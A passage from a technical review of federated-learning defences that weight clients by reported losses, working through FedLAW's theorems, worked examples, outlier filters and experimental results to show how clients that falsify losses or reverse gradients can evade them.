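$$h_j = w_j + \alpha\beta\; g_j \cdot \Bigl(\sum_i w_i \tilde g_i\Bigr) - \beta \tilde f_j$$

The first term is the client's current weight, so a client that already has influence starts with an advantage. The second is positive if the client's first gradient points in broadly the same direction as the weighted average of the second gradients, and negative if it points the other way. The third subtracts the loss that the client reports. Nothing checks this loss against the client's gradient, so a false value directly changes the score.

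To turn scores into weights, the server keeps the $s$ highest scores and sets the other clients' weights to zero. It then adds the same constant to each score it kept, replaces negative results with zero and caps the rest at $t$, choosing the constant so that the weights add up to 1. This procedure finds the allowed weights closest to the scores. Finally, the server goes back to the original model and updates it with the first gradients and the new weights.

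The second exchange adds communication, so in their experiments Parsa and colleagues update the weights only in the first 20 of 200 or 400 rounds. They assume that attacks occur early. A client that still had its weight after those 20 rounds would keep it for the rest of training, whatever it did later. If attacks may start late, they suggest continuing the updates or repeating them periodically.

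### One round in numbers

Four clients, each with a weight of 0.25, train a model with one parameter. The three honest clients return a gradient of 2 in both exchanges and report losses of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The fourth has a true loss of 1.1 but sends a reversed gradient of −2 in both exchanges. Let $\alpha = \beta = 0.1$, $s = 3$ and $t = 0.4$. The weighted average of the second gradients is $0.25 \times (2+2+2-2) = 1$.

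| Client | Current weight | Alignment term | Loss term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, loss 1.0 | 0.25 | +0.02 | −0.10 | 0.17 |
| Honest, loss 1.1 | 0.25 | +0.02 | −0.11 | 0.16 |
| Honest, loss 1.2 | 0.25 | +0.02 | −0.12 | 0.15 |
| Attacker, true report of 1.1 | 0.25 | −0.02 | −0.11 | 0.12 |
| Attacker, false report of 0.7 | 0.25 | −0.02 | −0.07 | 0.16 |

If the attacker reports its true loss, it has the lowest score and the server drops it. The remaining scores add up to 0.48, so the server adds 0.173 to each and gets weights of 0.343, 0.333 and 0.323. The combined gradient is 2, which is the correct value. BSUM, which uses only the losses, would have dropped the honest client with a loss of 1.2 and kept the attacker.

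If the attacker reports 0.7 instead, FedLAW drops that same honest client. The attacker gets a weight of 0.33, and the combined gradient falls from 2 to 0.68. Any report below 0.8 would be enough. To beat a rival, the attacker has to under-report by enough to offset its alignment penalty, which in units of loss is

$$\alpha\,(g_i - g_j)\cdot\sum_k w_k \tilde g_k = 0.1 \times 4 \times 1 = 0.4$$

The factor $\beta$ cancels because it multiplies both the loss and the alignment. The step size $\alpha$ multiplies only the alignment, so a small step makes the penalty easy to offset.

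### The layers of defence

In addition to using alignment, Parsa and colleagues recommend that the server first remove clients with abnormally low reported losses, for example with a test based on the median absolute deviation (MAD). The MAD measures the normal spread of the reports as their median distance from the median report. A common convention is to flag a value more than about 4.4 times the MAD from the median.

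This test works well against one liar among many similar clients, but a large group of liars shifts the median and inflates the MAD. Suppose 120 honest clients have losses spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.4, and 80 liars all report 0. The median of the 200 reports is 0.233 and the MAD is 0.133. The false reports are only 1.75 times the MAD from the median, so the server accepts them all. If the honest losses are between 0.29 and 0.31 instead, the test catches reports of 0 but not reports of 0.24, which are well below every honest loss.

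The server also clips gradients, and the analysis assumes that this keeps the norm of a malicious gradient no larger than the largest honest norm. The weight cap then limits each client's share but, as with BSUM, does little against a group. Among 200 clients, 80 attackers with high enough scores would fill 80 of the 120 places.

The alignment term is meant to catch attackers that get past these limits. Data poisoning usually gives a client both a high loss and a badly aligned gradient. An attacker that trains on clean data and reverses its gradient has a normal loss, so only the alignment term lowers its score. The last step keeps the clients with the $s$ highest scores, but it adds no evidence, so it can't correct errors in the ranking.

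### The guarantee with true losses

Theorem 2 in Parsa and colleagues' paper covers malicious clients that send false gradients while the server has true losses. It limits the bias, which is the distance between the expected combined gradient and the honest clients' average gradient $g$. With high probability, the bias is at most

$$\eta = \sqrt{2b\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha} + C\right)} + \frac{2b}{\sqrt{n-b}}\,H + \varepsilon_S$$

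Here $b$ is the number of malicious clients, and $\varepsilon$ bounds how far honest clients' expected losses lie from their average. $H$ bounds how far honest gradients typically lie from $g$, and $\varepsilon_S$ is the error from computing gradients on small batches. $C$ contains several other terms for differences between gradients and for sampling noise.

The theorem assumes that a constant $L$ limits how fast each client's gradient changes as the model changes, and that $\alpha$ is at most $1/L$. It also requires the clipping condition and $n \ge 2b+2$, which is slightly stronger than an honest majority. If $\eta$ is smaller than the length of $g$, the expected combined gradient is less than 90 degrees from $g$, so it still points in a useful direction. If $\eta$ is larger, the theorem does not rule out a combined gradient that is zero or points backwards.

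Even with true losses, this condition is hard to meet when there are many attackers. $C$ is at least $2H^2$, so with 80 attackers among 200 clients, the terms in $H$ alone add up to more than $32H$. The honest gradients would have to differ from their average by less than about 3% of its length. Parsa and colleagues report that their measured $\varepsilon$ is very small even when the data are highly heterogeneous, but $\varepsilon$ is only one of the terms.

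The proof also treats malicious clients' losses like honest clients' losses, assuming that they too lie close to the average. This assumption fits an attacker that has clean data, reports its loss truthfully and reverses its gradient, but not one that under-reports its loss.

### The guarantee with false losses

Theorem 8 allows both the gradients and the losses of malicious clients to be false, provided that the losses are not negative. The bound becomes

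$$\tilde\eta = \sqrt{2b\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}\Bigl(\varepsilon + \frac{b}{n-b}\,m_{\text{avg}}\Bigr) + C\right)} + \frac{2b}{\sqrt{n-b}}\,H + \varepsilon_S$$

where $m_{\text{avg}}$ is the honest clients' average loss.

The new term arises when the proof compares the server's chosen weights with equal weights on all the honest clients. The chosen weights must score at least as well on $\Phi$. Whenever the server admits a malicious client, it leaves out an honest one. If the reported losses are true, the two clients' losses roughly cancel, leaving only the small difference $\varepsilon$. But if the malicious client's report may be false, we know only that it is at least 0, so nothing cancels the honest client's loss. Up to $b$ such losses remain, each about $m_{\text{avg}}$.

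For 200 clients, 80 of them malicious, with $m_{\text{avg}} = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the new term alone gives

$$\sqrt{2 \times 80 \times \frac{1}{0.1} \times \frac{80}{120} \times 1} \approx 33$$

The bound would be about 103 at the step size of 0.01 that Parsa and colleagues used in their experiments. It is informative only if it is smaller than the length of $g$.

That length has a limit of its own. For a smooth loss, a gradient step of size $1/L$ lowers the loss by at least $\|g\|^2/2L$. An honest loss that cannot go below 0 cannot fall by more than its current value, so $\|g\|^2 \le 2L\,m_{\text{avg}}$. Because the theorem requires $\alpha \le 1/L$, it follows that $\|g\|^2 \le 2m_{\text{avg}}/\alpha$. In the example, $g$ can be at most 4.5 long, and the bound of 33 is more than seven times that. In general,

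$$\tilde\eta \;\ge\; \frac{b}{\sqrt{n-b}}\,\|g\|$$

Theorem 8 can therefore be informative only if $b^2 < n-b$, which allows at most 2 malicious clients out of 10, 13 out of 200, or 31 out of 1,000. Even then it may be uninformative, because the other terms also have to be small. Parsa and colleagues ran their main experiments with 20 to 80 malicious clients out of 200, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for any of them.

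A better proof might raise these numbers, but it could not extend the guarantee to 80 attackers. Suppose the honest losses average 0.30, all honest gradients are the same and have length 1, and $\alpha = 0.01$. To a first approximation, $\Phi$ is the weighted average loss minus $\alpha$ times the squared length of the combined gradient. Choosing all 120 honest clients gives $0.30 - 0.01 = 0.29$. Choosing 40 honest clients and 80 attackers that report losses of 0.24 and send reversed gradients gives about 0.26. FedLAW minimizes $\Phi$, so it favors the choice with the attackers, even though the combined gradient then points opposite to the honest one and has a third of its length. The bias is then $\tfrac{4}{3}\|g\|$.

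Theorem 3 extends the analysis from one round to the whole of training. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the weights converge to a critical point of $\Phi$, and Parsa and colleagues then apply the bound from Theorem 2 to that point. But Theorem 2 concerns the weights that minimize $\Phi$, and a critical point need not be a minimum. When $s = n-b$ and $t = 1/(n-b)$, every allowed set of weights gives exactly $n-b$ clients the same weight. These sets are isolated from one another, so each counts as a critical point, including those that give weight to every attacker. Convergence therefore does not show that the server has excluded any attackers.

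### Does under-reporting have to fail in the end?

Parsa and colleagues also discuss an attacker that sends a misaligned gradient and reports a loss only slightly below the honest level. They accept that the attacker may gain weight at first, but argue that the extra weight makes its misalignment more visible in the next round, so that within a few rounds its score is "mathematically driven to be lower than its honest peers". In their simulation, under-reporting delayed the attacker's exclusion but did not prevent it. The general argument has several gaps.

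The derivation overstates the alignment penalty. When all weights are equal, the score contains the sum of the clients' gradients divided by $n$, as equation 28 correctly shows. Equation 30, which subtracts one client's score from another's, omits the factor $1/n$. With 80 of 200 clients sending reversed gradients of length 1 and $\alpha = 0.01$, equation 30 gives a penalty of 0.8, but the correct figure is 0.004. If honest losses lie between 0.29 and 0.31, a report of 0.24 passes the outlier test. That report is at least 0.05 below every honest loss, a gap more than ten times the penalty.

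Longer gradients would help the defence because the penalty grows with the square of their length, reaching 0.05 at a length of about 3.5. In the paper's experiments, clients train for three passes over their data before replying, so the vectors they return may be much longer than a single gradient. The outcome therefore depends on whether the alignment penalty is larger than the largest false reduction in loss that the outlier test accepts, and neither the test nor the theorems guarantee this.

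The extra weight also lowers the attacker's misalignment penalty, because the server measures alignment against a weighted average that includes the attacker, and more weight moves that average towards it. In the example with four clients, the penalty falls from 0.4 in the first round to 0.27 in the second. With a large group of attackers, the penalty can change sign. Once 80 attackers hold two thirds of the weight, the average is $\tfrac13 g - \tfrac23 g = -\tfrac13 g$, so the alignment term rewards the attackers and penalizes the honest clients. This can happen whenever more than a third of all clients are attackers.

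Theorem 8 is the relevant result when clients may report false losses, but it is uninformative if more than 13 of 200 clients are attackers. Parsa and colleagues cite Theorem 2 to argue that the combined gradient would still point in roughly the honest direction, but that theorem assumes the reported losses are true.

The conclusion would not follow even if the combined gradient pointed in roughly the right direction. For example, if $g = (1, 0)$ and the combined gradient is $(0.3, 0.6)$, the angle between them is 63 degrees. An attacker's gradient of $(-0.1, 0.99)$ points slightly against $g$, but its inner product with the combined gradient is 0.56, compared with only 0.30 for an honest client that sends $(1, 0)$.

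The last step of the argument omits the weight that the attacker has already gained. The full comparison between attacker $j$ and honest client $i$ in the next round, in units of loss, is

$$\frac{w_j - w_i}{\beta} - \alpha\,(g_i - g_j)\cdot\tilde F + (\tilde f_i - \tilde f_j)$$

where $\tilde F$ is the weighted average of the second gradients. Parsa and colleagues include the difference in weights in equation 32 and leave it out of the score they define in equation 33. They then argue that this shorter score becomes negative. Suppose the server has given the attacker a weight of 1/120 and excluded the honest client. The missing term is then 0.83 at $\beta = 0.01$, and 83 at $\beta = 0.0001$, the lowest value in the range that they searched for their main experiments. Either is far larger than the alignment penalty of 0.004.

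In the four-client example, one false report is enough to exclude an honest client for as long as the gradients and losses stay the same. After the first round, the attacker has a weight of 0.33 and the excluded client has a weight of 0. Even if the attacker then reports its true loss of 1.1, it still scores 0.21, while the excluded client scores −0.11. Each client's weight is capped at 0.4, so the other two clients can hold at most 0.8 between them, and the attacker's weight never falls below 0.2.

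The cap in Parsa and colleagues' experiments leaves more room for recovery. They set $t = 1/(s-10)$, which is 1/110 when $s = 120$, so a client's weight can fall gradually to zero. If the shorter score stays negative, the attacker loses weight in every round, as they predict. But at $\beta = 0.01$ and a score of −0.02, its weight falls by only about 0.0002 per round relative to an honest client's. Losing a weight of 1/120 would take more than 40 rounds, and the server updates the weights in only 20. If the attacker can repeat a lie that offsets the penalty, the score never becomes negative.

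### When the attacker stays aligned

An attacker can avoid the alignment penalty by sending a gradient close to the honest average. Parsa and colleagues reply that such an attack is "inherently weak", because the cap limits each client's weight and the gradient hardly changes how the model trains. This argument is convincing for a single client, whose weight cannot exceed 1/120 in the example.

The reply assumes that malicious clients are few, but a large group can do more harm. Suppose attackers fill 80 of the 120 places, and each sends a gradient of length 1 with a component of 0.9 along the honest direction and 0.44 along a second direction that they all share. Each attacker then has 90% of an honest client's alignment. The model still advances at 93% of the honest speed, but each round it also drifts in the second direction at 29% of the honest speed. The attackers can choose that direction,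 for example to make the model misread images that contain a certain mark.

Parsa and colleagues support their reply with tests of LIE ("Little Is Enough"), an attack in which malicious clients send the average update plus a small multiple of the standard deviation. They point out that even FedAvg, which has no defence, does relatively well against it. This is true on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but less so on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. There, at the lower of two levels of heterogeneity, FedAvg's accuracy falls from 74% with 10% malicious clients to 45% with 40%, where FedLAW reaches 42%. On MNIST with highly heterogeneous data and 40% malicious clients, FedLAW reaches 70% and FedAvg 84%. Updates that stay close to the honest average can evidently do serious damage when many clients send them, and FedLAW's alignment term offers little protection.

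## Experiments with corrupted data and truthful losses

In most experiments on loss-based weighting, the experimenters corrupt some clients' data or updates, but all clients still measure and report their loss correctly. Such experiments can show whether a high loss identifies a bad client, but not what happens when a bad client reports a falsely low loss.

### How Li and colleagues tested ARFL

Li and colleagues simulated a server and its clients on three datasets. They split the CIFAR-10 photographs among 100 clients so that each had about the same mix of the ten classes. In FEMNIST, each of 1,039 clients held one writer's handwritten characters. In the third dataset, Shakespeare's plays, each of 71 clients held the lines of one speaking role, and the model had to predict the next character of text.

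They then corrupted 30% or 50% of the clients in one of three ways. With shuffled labels, a client randomly reassigned its labels among its examples. With flipped labels, a client gave all its examples the same label, chosen at random for that client. With noisy inputs, a client added random noise to every pixel or, for Shakespeare, shuffled half the characters.

The experiments compared ARFL with FedAvg and three defences that use only the updates. RFA replaces the average update with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Multi-Krum keeps the updates that lie closest to their neighbours. CFL splits the clients into two groups according to the direction of their updates. The table gives the percentage accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images, averaged over five runs.

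| Method | No corruption | Shuffled, 30% | Shuffled, 50% | Flipped, 30% | Flipped, 50% | Noisy, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARFL | 73.4 | 71.7 | 69.7 | 71.8 | 70.3 | 73.3 |
| FedAvg | 73.6 | 61.2 | 47.0 | 65.0 | 51.8 | 73.6 |
| RFA | 71.4 | 57.9 | 40.3 | 55.5 | 40.9 | 73.7 |
| Multi-Krum | 67.0 | 59.3 | 52.3 | 60.2 | 48.0 | 73.5 |
| CFL | 71.7 | 52.5 | 50.3 | 52.9 | 51.7 | 55.3 |

When half the clients had wrong labels, ARFL's accuracy fell by less than four points and FedAvg's by more than 20. The difference was larger on FEMNIST with labels shuffled on half the clients, where ARFL reached 81.4% and FedAvg 39.7%. FedAvg's result there also varied widely from run to run, with a standard deviation of 21 points. On Shakespeare with labels flipped on half the clients, ARFL reached 51.7% and FedAvg 41.9%.

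The experiments with noisy inputs provide little evidence about ARFL. On CIFAR-10, the noise did not harm FedAvg, so a defence had no damage to repair. On FEMNIST, it harmed FedAvg slightly, and Multi-Krum handled the noise a little better than ARFL.

ARFL had an advantage in these experiments because Li and colleagues used a smaller $\lambda$ when they knew that some clients were corrupted. A real operator would have to choose $\lambda$ without knowing whether any were.

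### Why the truthful losses worked so well

Shuffled labels are unpredictable, so a model that has not memorised them has an average loss of at least about 2.3 on CIFAR-10. Honest clients' losses fall as the model learns, so the gap between their losses and those of clients with shuffled labels widens.

ARFL clients measure their loss before they train, which helps. In these tests, a client made five passes over its data per round on CIFAR-10 and 20 on FEMNIST, perhaps enough to memorise some of its shuffled labels and so lower a loss measured after training.

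ARFL's cut-off formula shows how far apart the groups must be. Suppose that all clients hold equal amounts of data, that a fraction $c$ of them is corrupted, and that $\lambda = M$, the total number of examples. To exclude the corrupted clients completely, the server needs their losses to exceed the honest average by at least

$$\frac{1}{1-c}$$

This is 1.4 with 30% corrupted clients, 2 with 50%, 2.5 with 60% and 3.3 with 70%. Shuffled labels can produce gaps of this size, though the larger ones are harder to reach. That may be why ARFL's accuracy on CIFAR-10 changed little until more than 60% of the clients had shuffled labels. On FEMNIST, where guessing gives a higher loss because there are 62 classes, accuracy stayed above 79% with 70% of the clients corrupted.

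ARFL could cope with a corrupted majority because the corrupted clients' labels were wrong in different ways. No model fits many sets of random labels at once, so only the uncorrupted clients had low losses. If 70% of clients gave every example the same label, a model that always predicted this label would have a low loss on most of the data. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ARFL cannot handle so many corrupted clients if they all shift their data towards the same distribution.

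In a smaller test, three of ten clients had shuffled labels, and their weights all reached zero only after 350 of 1,000 rounds. By then, the seven honest clients had roughly the weights that FedAvg would have given them if the other three had not taken part. The corrupted clients ended with zero weight at any $\lambda$ up to $2.5M$, and accuracy was highest at $\lambda = M$.

Training loss was a less reliable sign of corruption when clients' data were heterogeneous. When Li and colleagues split CIFAR-10 more unevenly and shuffled the labels of 30% of the clients, accuracy fluctuated from round to round. They suggest that no single model then suits all the honest clients, so honest clients' losses also stay high and the corrupted clients stand out less. They also concede that an honest client whose data are hard to learn would be given less weight.

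### FedLAW's tests on harder data

ARFL dates from 2021, and Li and colleagues compared it only with methods published between 2017 and 2020. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* reports tests of FedLAW under harder conditions against several of the same methods, but not against ARFL.

Parsa and colleagues divided 200 clients into ten groups of 20, one for each class. An image went to the group for its own class with probability 0.6 or 0.9, and otherwise to one of the other groups. They then filled whole groups with malicious clients. When 40% of clients were malicious and the probability was 0.9, honest clients held less than 7% of the images in four of the ten classes. Even a defence that excluded every attacker would leave the model with few examples of those classes.

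They tested five attacks:

- **Flipped labels:** the client swaps each digit $l$ for $9-l$, or does the equivalent with other classes, and trains on the result.
- **Backdoor:** the client puts a black square in the middle of each image, gives the image a random label and trains on it.
- **Reversed gradients:** the client trains on clean data but changes the sign of its gradient.
- **Double attack:** half of the malicious clients reverse their gradients in the second round, and the other half send randomly altered model parameters in the fifth.
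- **LIE:** the malicious clients send updates that stay close to the average.

In all five attacks, the clients compute their own losses and report them truthfully. A client with flipped labels or a backdoor reports its loss on the corrupted data, and a client that reverses its gradient reports a normal loss. Parsa and colleagues also gave FedLAW the true number of malicious clients, as they did for some of the competing methods.

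The next table gives the accuracy in percent with 40% malicious clients and the more heterogeneous data. "Best rival" is the most accurate of ten other defences in each test.

| Attack | MNIST: FedLAW | FedAvg | Best rival | CIFAR-10: FedLAW | FedAvg | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | 87.5 | 56.1 | 87.5 | 58.9 | 41.2 | 53.6 |
| Backdoor | 87.9 | 79.7 | 81.5 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 59.7 |
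| Reversed gradients | 87.4 | 10.0 | 83.8 | 59.4 | 10.0 | 56.2 |
| Double attack | 87.5 | 68.3 | 85.5 | 60.0 | 39.5 | 59.0 |
| LIE | 70.1 | 84.2 | 82.7 | 28.3 | 33.0 | 34.1 |

FedLAW did well against every attack except LIE, although its lead over the best rival was often small. With flipped labels on MNIST, it only matched Bulyan, a 2018 method that compares updates and ignores losses. Li and colleagues did not test Bulyan, so part of ARFL's large lead may reflect which methods they compared it with. The later FedLAW results agree with theirs that RFA does poorly, as it reached only 55% in the same MNIST test.

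CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, was harder. With 40% malicious clients and the less heterogeneous data, FedLAW reached 37.5% accuracy under flipped labels and 38.0% under reversed gradients, compared with 26.9% and 1.0% for FedAvg. With the more heterogeneous data, FedLAW's accuracy fell to 21.5% and 18.4%, and in the double attack one competing method did slightly better.

### When the loss gives the attacker away

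Parsa and colleagues also counted how many malicious clients FedLAW gave almost no weight. Under the backdoor attack, it did this to all of them at every setting, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. With flipped labels, it did this to at least 94%. Both attacks raise the loss that the client truthfully reports.

Attackers that reverse their gradients report normal losses, so FedLAW can detect them only by alignment. It caught at least 97% of these attackers on CIFAR-10, but only 82% to 93% on MNIST. At the lowest MNIST detection rate, about 11 of 60 attackers kept some weight.

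A high loss stands out because honest losses are similar. Parsa and colleagues measured how far honest clients' expected losses lay from their average. Even with 40% malicious clients and the more heterogeneous data, the mean distance over training was about 0.01 on CIFAR-10 and 0.04 on MNIST, compared with typical training losses of around 1. On MNIST, the distance reached 0.33 in the first rounds of some runs.

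The LIE attack produces neither a high loss nor a badly aligned gradient. Parsa and colleagues tested it in 24 combinations of dataset, heterogeneity and number of attackers. FedAvg, which has no defence, was more accurate than FedLAW in 20 of them, sometimes by only a fraction of a percentage point. On CIFAR-100 with 20% attackers and the more heterogeneous data, FedAvg reached 29.2% accuracy and FedLAW reached 16.6%.

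FedLAW probably does worse than no defence here because it always excludes a fixed number of clients. If it cannot tell who the attackers are, it may exclude honest clients instead and so raise the attackers' combined weight.

### Reversed gradients and the loss-only rule

Parsa and colleagues compared FedLAW with BSUM, the capped rule that uses only losses, to see what the gradients add. They used MNIST with ten clients, four of them malicious, and tested all the attacks except LIE.

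Both methods eventually took the weight away from the malicious clients. They differed little under flipped labels and backdoors, but under reversed gradients and the double attack, BSUM reacted later, trained more slowly and ended with a less accurate model. According to Parsa and colleagues, this is because these attackers' losses at first look like everyone else's.

They do not explain why BSUM reacts to reversed gradients, but a likely reason is that the attack raises the attacker's own loss. In this test, each client held mostly one digit. A client that held mostly sevens and reversed its gradient would make the model worse at recognising sevens, so its loss on its own data would rise. Since it reported truthfully, BSUM would receive the higher loss. If the client kept reporting its old, normal loss, BSUM would have no evidence of the attack.

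### When unreliable clients are the majority

*Robust Server Defense Against Unreliable Clients in One-Shot Fair Collaborative Machine Learning* (Wu, Curtis and Robinson, 2026) tested two other rules that use losses, FedNolowe (the linear rule) and FedAsl (which favours losses near the median).

In their setting, unlike in ordinary federated learning, each of five clients contacts the server only once and sends it a dataset, usually a synthetic version of its own data, instead of an update. Reliable clients first process their data so that a model trained on it treats two groups of people similarly. Unreliable clients skip this step and send biased data. The server trains a model on each client's dataset and computes the losses itself, so clients cannot report false ones.

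One task was to predict whether law students would pass the bar exam. The table gives the difference between two racial groups in the share of students the model predicted would pass.

| Method | 1 of 5 unreliable | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned weights with trusted data | 0.037 | 0.038 | 0.040 |
| FedAsl | 0.040 | 0.057 | 0.495 |
| FedNolowe | 0.087 | 0.153 | 0.257 |
| No defence | 0.147 | 0.225 | 0.313 |

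FedAsl worked well until the unreliable clients became the majority. It then did worse than using no defence, because the median loss came from an unreliable client. In a simplified version of the test where all the reliable clients sent identical data, FedAsl gave the three unreliable clients 93% of the weight.

FedNolowe does not use the median, and in that version it still gave the two reliable clients the highest weights, 0.23 each compared with 0.18 or 0.19 for the others. But its weights never differ much, so the unreliable clients together still had more than half of the total weight.

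Wu and colleagues' own method gave the unreliable clients no weight. It learns the weights by checking the resulting model on small trusted datasets. The server must hold one for each client that resembles that client's data. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be feasible everywhere.

Even a loss computed by the server may not reveal much about some kinds of bad data. On a second task, predicting from Dutch data whether someone has a prestigious job, FedNolowe gave reliable and unreliable clients almost the same weights, which means their losses were almost the same. A model can fit biased data easily. Accuracy did not expose the problem either. With three unreliable clients on the law school task, FedAsl and FedNolowe both reached about 88%, compared with 85% for the much fairer learned weights.

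### Watching how the loss changes

The detector of Bhaskar and colleagues looks for suspicious changes in the losses that clients report. It uses the relative change from one round to the next:

$$\Delta_i^{(t)} = \frac{\bigl|\ell_i^{(t)} - \ell_i^{(t-1)}\bigr|}{\ell_i^{(t-1)} + \epsilon}$$

Here $\ell_i^{(t)}$ is the loss that client $i$ reports in round $t$, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The server reduces a client's weight for several rounds if the change is very large, or if it is very small while the loss is still above a set minimum.

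Among the methods here, this is the only one its designers tested mainly against false losses. Five clients trained on MNIST for 20 rounds, and one altered its reported loss. Final accuracy was 84% with the detector and 41% with FedAvg.

The false report alone cannot explain that difference. FedAvg does not use reported losses, so a client that changed only its reported loss would not affect FedAvg's model. Either the malicious client also trained differently, or FedAvg did badly for some other reason, such as the heterogeneous data. A result for FedAvg without an attack would help to settle this, but Bhaskar and colleagues do not give one. They also do not state how large the false losses were, or whether they were too high or too low.

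The plots show sudden jumps in the malicious client's reports, which the detector is designed to catch. A more careful client could avoid these jumps by reporting 0.01 in every round from the start. The change would then always be zero, and the loss would probably be below the minimum at which the server flags a constant value. The client could also report a smoothly falling series that resembled an honest client's. Neither lie would increase the client's weight, because this method only reduces weights, but either would let a client with bad data avoid a penalty.

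### If the corrupted clients had hidden their losses

ARFL's results give a good idea of how it would perform against a client that reports a falsely low loss. In one CIFAR-10 test, half the clients have shuffled labels. A client that shuffles its labels deliberately can keep the originals, measure an ordinary loss on them, and report that loss while training on the shuffled labels.

If all the corrupted clients reported losses as low as the clean clients' losses, ARFL's weights would be almost the same as FedAvg's, and the corrupted updates would be as harmful as before. ARFL's accuracy should therefore fall from 69.7% to about FedAvg's 47.0%. Its advantage of nearly 23 points depends on corrupted clients reporting their high losses truthfully.

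The corrupted clients could do even more damage by reporting a loss of 0. If the honest clients' losses were 1, the corrupted half would get 75% of the weight.

FedLAW would keep some protection, because it would still have the gradients. But a client with flipped labels that reported an honest-looking loss would be as hard to detect by its loss as a client that reversed its gradient, and FedLAW missed up to 18% of the gradient-reversing clients on MNIST. A reversed gradient is also unusually easy to detect with an alignment check. Training on flipped labels may well produce a gradient less clearly opposed to the honest ones, and FedLAW would then miss more of the corrupted clients.

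## Experiments with falsified losses

Few researchers have simulated clients that report false losses. The most direct test of under-reporting, by Parsa and colleagues, covers only small understatements on one easy dataset. In the other experiments, clients either overstate their losses or give false scores to one another's models.

### Small lies told to FedLAW

Parsa and colleagues trained a three-layer network on MNIST with 200 clients, 80 of them malicious, using their more heterogeneous split of the data. Each attacker replaced its gradient $g_j$ with $-g_j + 0.1u_j$, where $u_j$ is a random direction of length 1. It then reported a loss of

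$$\hat f_j = \mu - \rho\sigma$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest clients' losses. The experiment used values of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 for $\rho$, with five runs of each.

All clients started with a weight of 0.005. In every case, the attackers' mean weight fell below 0.0001, so all 80 of them together had less weight than one honest client. This happened at about round 22 when $\rho$, which sets the size of the lie, was 0, and at about round 28 when it was 0.3 or 1.

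The lies were probably too small to offset the reversed gradients. In a separate measurement on MNIST, described below, the honest losses had a standard deviation of roughly 0.05, so even the largest lie lowered the reported loss by only about 0.05. By the earlier calculation, FedLAW's penalty for a reversed gradient exceeds this amount once the gradients are longer than about 3.5, and they may well have been longer here.

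The test has no baseline in which attackers report their true losses. Even with $\rho = 0$, they report the honest clients' average loss instead of their own, which the reversed gradients may have raised. The six-round delay therefore reflects the effect of falsifying losses by a larger amount, rather than the full effect of falsifying them.

The attackers' weights collapsed only after round 20, so the server must have updated the weights for longer than the usual 20 rounds. Under the usual schedule, the attackers would have kept their round-20 weights for the rest of training. If those weights were still 0.001 each, they would have made up 8% of the total.

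Parsa and colleagues report the weights in this test but not the model's accuracy, so the harm done in the first 20 or so rounds is unknown. They did not repeat the test on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Their attackers used the same $\rho$ throughout, although the paper's threat model assumes attackers have full knowledge of the system. An informed attacker could understate its loss by more whenever its weight fell, or make its gradient less obviously wrong. They also did not test clients that train on flipped labels and report an honest-looking loss.

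In these experiments, BSUM, the capped rule that uses only losses, was tested only with truthful reports. The lies that failed against FedLAW would probably have worked against BSUM, which gives equal weight to the 120 clients that report the lowest losses. If honest losses follow a normal distribution, 60 of the 120 honest clients are below the mean. With $\rho = 0$, attackers would fill the other 60 places and get half the weight, enough for their reversed gradients to cancel the honest ones. With $\rho = 1$, all 80 attackers would be among the 120 selected clients, and the model would move backwards.

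Such small differences would hardly change ARFL's weights. With $\lambda = M$ and losses understated by 0.05, the attackers would have about 41% of the weight, compared with 40% under FedAvg. ARFL would amplify the attack only slightly, but it would not defend against it.

### How outlier filters work

Parsa and colleagues left out larger lies because, they write, reports 1.5 or 2 standard deviations below the honest mean "can be easily filtered". They suggest filtering by z-score or by median absolute deviation (MAD), but do not test whether this works.

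For the z-score filter, the server subtracts the mean of all the reported losses from each one and divides the result by their standard deviation. It then rejects reports whose score is below a cut-off such as −2 or −3.

Suppose nine honest clients report losses of 0.26, 0.27, ..., 0.34, and a tenth client falsely reports 0. The mean is 0.27 and the standard deviation is 0.093, so the false report has a z-score of $-0.27/0.093 \approx -2.9$. A cut-off of −2 flags it, but a cut-off of −3 does not. A single client among ten can never score below −3, because a lower report also increases the standard deviation.

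The MAD filter is less sensitive to a single extreme value:

1. The server finds the median of the reports, which is 0.295 in the example.
2. It measures each report's distance from the median. The distances are between 0.005 and 0.045 for the honest clients, and 0.295 for the liar.
3. It takes the median of these distances, which is 0.025. This is the MAD.
4. It divides each distance by the MAD. The false report is 11.8 MADs below the median.

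The usual cut-off is about 4.4 MADs from the median, which corresponds to three standard deviations when the reports follow a normal distribution. The server therefore rejects the report of 0, but it would accept a report of 0.19, which is 4.2 MADs from the median and well below the lowest honest loss of 0.26.

Both filters can reject honest clients. If the tenth client has unusually easy data and a true loss of 0.15, its loss is 5.8 MADs below the median and has a z-score of −2.6, so the MAD filter and a z-score filter with a cut-off of −2 both reject it. A client that has random labels and falsely reports a loss of 0.30 passes both filters. A stricter cut-off catches smaller falsifications but also removes more honest clients. With a z-score cut-off of −2, the server would reject about 2% of honest clients in each round even if their losses followed a normal distribution and no client falsified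 its loss.

### When many clients tell the same lie

The filters compare each report with all the reports, including the false ones. If a fraction $c$ of clients report a loss that is $d$ below the honest mean, the overall mean falls by $cd$. The false reports also increase the standard deviation, so the liars' z-score is

$$z = -\frac{(1-c)\,d}{\sqrt{(1-c)\,\sigma^2 + c(1-c)\,d^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ is again the honest standard deviation. However large the lie, the score stays above $-\sqrt{(1-c)/c}$. With 40% liars, this limit is −1.22, so a cut-off of −2 never catches them.

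The median is also vulnerable, though less so when few clients lie. The next table assumes that honest losses follow a normal distribution and that all lying clients report the same low loss. The last column shows how far below the honest mean that loss can be, in standard deviations of the honest losses, and still be accepted by a MAD filter with a cut-off of 4.4.

| Share of liars | Lowest possible z-score | Largest lie the MAD filter accepts |
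|---|---|---|
| 10% | −3.0 | 3.5 |
| 20% | −2.0 | 4.4 |
| 30% | −1.5 | 6.0 |
| 40% | −1.2 | 9.5 |

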